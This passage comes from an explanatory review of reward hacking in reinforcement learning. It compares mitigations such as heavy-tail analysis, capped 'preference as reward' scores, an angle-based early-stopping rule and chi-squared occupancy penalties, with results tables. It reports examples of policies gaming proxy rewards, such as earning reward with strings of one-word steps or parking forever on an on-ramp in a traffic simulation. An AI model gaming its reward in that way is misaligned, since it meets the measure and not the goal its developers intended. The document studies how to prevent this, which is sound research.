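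The penalty works if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises the true return without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In one example, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The proxy is exactly right for answers more than 1 from the average, but has a light-tailed random error with mean zero and variance 4 for the rest. As the proxy score needed to keep an answer rises, the average quality of the kept answers falls back towards that of an ordinary answer, because the highest scores come from large positive errors on ordinary answers.

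To apply this, a designer needs to know how the proxy's errors are distributed, but measuring those errors requires the true reward. The designer can still observe the proxy's scores, and if those are light-tailed, the errors probably are too. The researchers scored 30,000 random texts with each of two open reward models, and used one of the models to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text with an unusually high score, and found that producing the best example 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

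So heavy tails probably do not explain the hacking of today's reward models, or at least of models like these two. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors are not independent of answer quality in practice, and that answers scored with large errors also tend to be bad.

### Rewards with a ceiling

A reward with an upper limit cannot be heavy-tailed, so a pass-or-fail reward has this advantage however sparse it is. Suppose a model passes a test by cheating once in a thousand attempts and otherwise fails. To raise its average reward by 0.5, it would have to cheat about half the time, which requires a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats from the original model. Summed step scores have no upper limit, which is why a string of one-word steps could earn far more reward than a correct solution.

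Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, *preference as reward*, replaces a learned score with

1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

where the reference score belongs to an answer from the model before this training. In the usual model of human choice, this is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993. Going from 5 points to 10 adds less than 0.007.

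They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on the same data with several versions of the reward. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the trained model's answers over those Gemma2-2B gave before this training, after a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score cut off one standard deviation from its running average | 0.0% |
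| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as reward | 70.8% |

The cut-off in the second row is also a limit, but it was tied to a running average and so rose with the model's scores, which probably explains the result. In a separate test with a fixed ceiling, a lower ceiling reduced hacking. The third row shows that levelling off is not essential, because rescaling keeps the reward linear between its minimum and maximum.

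A ceiling also leaves the order of answers unchanged, so a policy that always gave the highest-scoring answer to each question would be the same as before. It does change how much the model gains from extreme scores and how stable training is. Fu and colleagues find that very large rewards disrupt the network that estimates values during training. Their method helped less with GRPO, which has no such network, and made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse with the original score either. It also did little to improve the best version of each model. Its main benefit was that the good versions lasted longer, which gave a developer more time to stop training.

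If very large values of the true reward don't matter, a designer can put a ceiling on the proxy reward without knowing anything more about the true reward. If they do matter, the ceiling introduces an error into the proxy. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent trading stocks, where a limit on rewards would leave the agent with no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Stopping early

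Because a Goodhart drop begins only after the true return has risen, a designer who knew when to stop could avoid it. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for this. It needs an upper bound θ on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first step where

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the projected proxy

with distances measured between occupancy measures. The reasoning is geometric. A step can lower the return of some reward within θ of the proxy only if the step is at an angle of more than 90° − θ to the proxy. Later steps gain less and less proxy return for the distance they cover, so once the rule says stop, carrying on would be a gamble on which of the possible true rewards is the real one.

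In the three-action example, where the proxy wrongly ranks A above B, steepest ascent turns onto an edge at 79 degrees to the proxy once the agent has given up action C. The proxy gain per unit of distance then drops to 19 percent of its earlier rate. The actual angle between the proxy and true rewards is 54 degrees, and 0.19 is below sin 54°, which is 0.81, so the rule stops the agent at the turn. The agent keeps a true return of 0.61, whereas full training would have left it with 0.3.

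If the designer had believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 17 percent and the agent would have continued to the bad outcome. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have lost 0.09 of a possible return of 1.

In the simulations on small decision problems, the rule prevented every drop. It also threw away a good deal of true reward.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
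|---|---|---|
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% |
| TreeMDP | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Gridworld, terminal rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Gridworld, path rewards | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

(The ranges cover the two ways of controlling optimisation pressure.)

These losses are heavy, given that the problem affected only about a fifth of cases, usually mildly. Even among cases where a drop would have occurred, a line fitted to the results gives an average loss of about 39 percent for the smallest drops. The loss reaches zero only when the drop would have been about 21 percent of the range between the worst and best policies. The fit is loose, but the rule looks worthwhile mainly where a large drop would be intolerable. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

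Karwowski and colleagues could calculate θ in their simulations because they knew both the true reward and the proxy. A designer with only the proxy would have to estimate θ, perhaps by having experts score a sample of behaviour, and too low an estimate can bring back the full drop in true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a version of the method in which training continues with a more accurate proxy each time it reaches the stopping point. They prove that this version ends at the best policy for the true reward if the angle keeps shrinking towards zero.

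The density of the proxy reward does not by itself change the stopping point. Potential-based shaping leaves the projected reward unchanged, so the same path of policies would stop at the same point with a sparse reward or its shaped version.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Instead of an angle, *Correlated Proxies* uses the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, and counts a fall below that policy's true return as hacking. The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy. With each improvement measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy,

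true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure μ has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of

μ_new(s,a) / μ_ref(s,a) − 1

Suppose a reference policy earns a high proxy reward half the time and a low one the other half. A new policy drops everything in the low half and does everything in the high half twice as often. The ratio is 2 for everything the new policy does, so χ² is 1, and the proxy return improves by one standard deviation. If r is 0.8, the true return improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. But if the new policy does something the reference policy never did, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. In the traffic simulation, parking on the on-ramp forever comes close to this case.

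The paper therefore recommends training on the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². Compared with the usual KL penalty on actions, this penalises rare behaviour much more steeply, and it compares the states the policies reach as well as the actions they take. Comparing states matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far out of the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing states as well as actions makes no difference.

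The table gives the true return in five environments, where higher is better. The figures for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
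| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in every environment. It recovered most of the possible improvement in the traffic and diabetes simulations but little in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy cannot add that missing term to the reward.

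These figures are also somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true return, which a designer could not do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes this criticism and proposes to train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation. With the proxy rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

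r × proxy return − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy return²)

This bound is tighter. In the example with the two halves, the proxy return and χ² are both 1, so the second term vanishes. The guaranteed improvement therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, exactly the gain in true return. In the experiments, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method, and broadly similar true returns.

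If the designer also knows which features the true reward depends on, such as speed and braking, a second version of the method considers only rewards built from those features. It did better against such rewards, but lost some of its advantage when the true reward also depended on another feature.

Both methods need a value for r, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose one. It used values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. Expert scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour would give an estimate, but they would not cover behaviour the reference policy never shows, for which the worst possible true reward is arbitrarily bad. In theory the penalty keeps the agent away from such behaviour entirely, but a neural network has to estimate the ratio of occupancies, and policies trained with the earlier method still sometimes behaved in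 ways the reference policy never did. Training the network for longer made this less common. In the pandemic and diabetes simulations the network flagged no unfamiliar behaviour, and the researchers could not tell whether there was none or the network had missed it.
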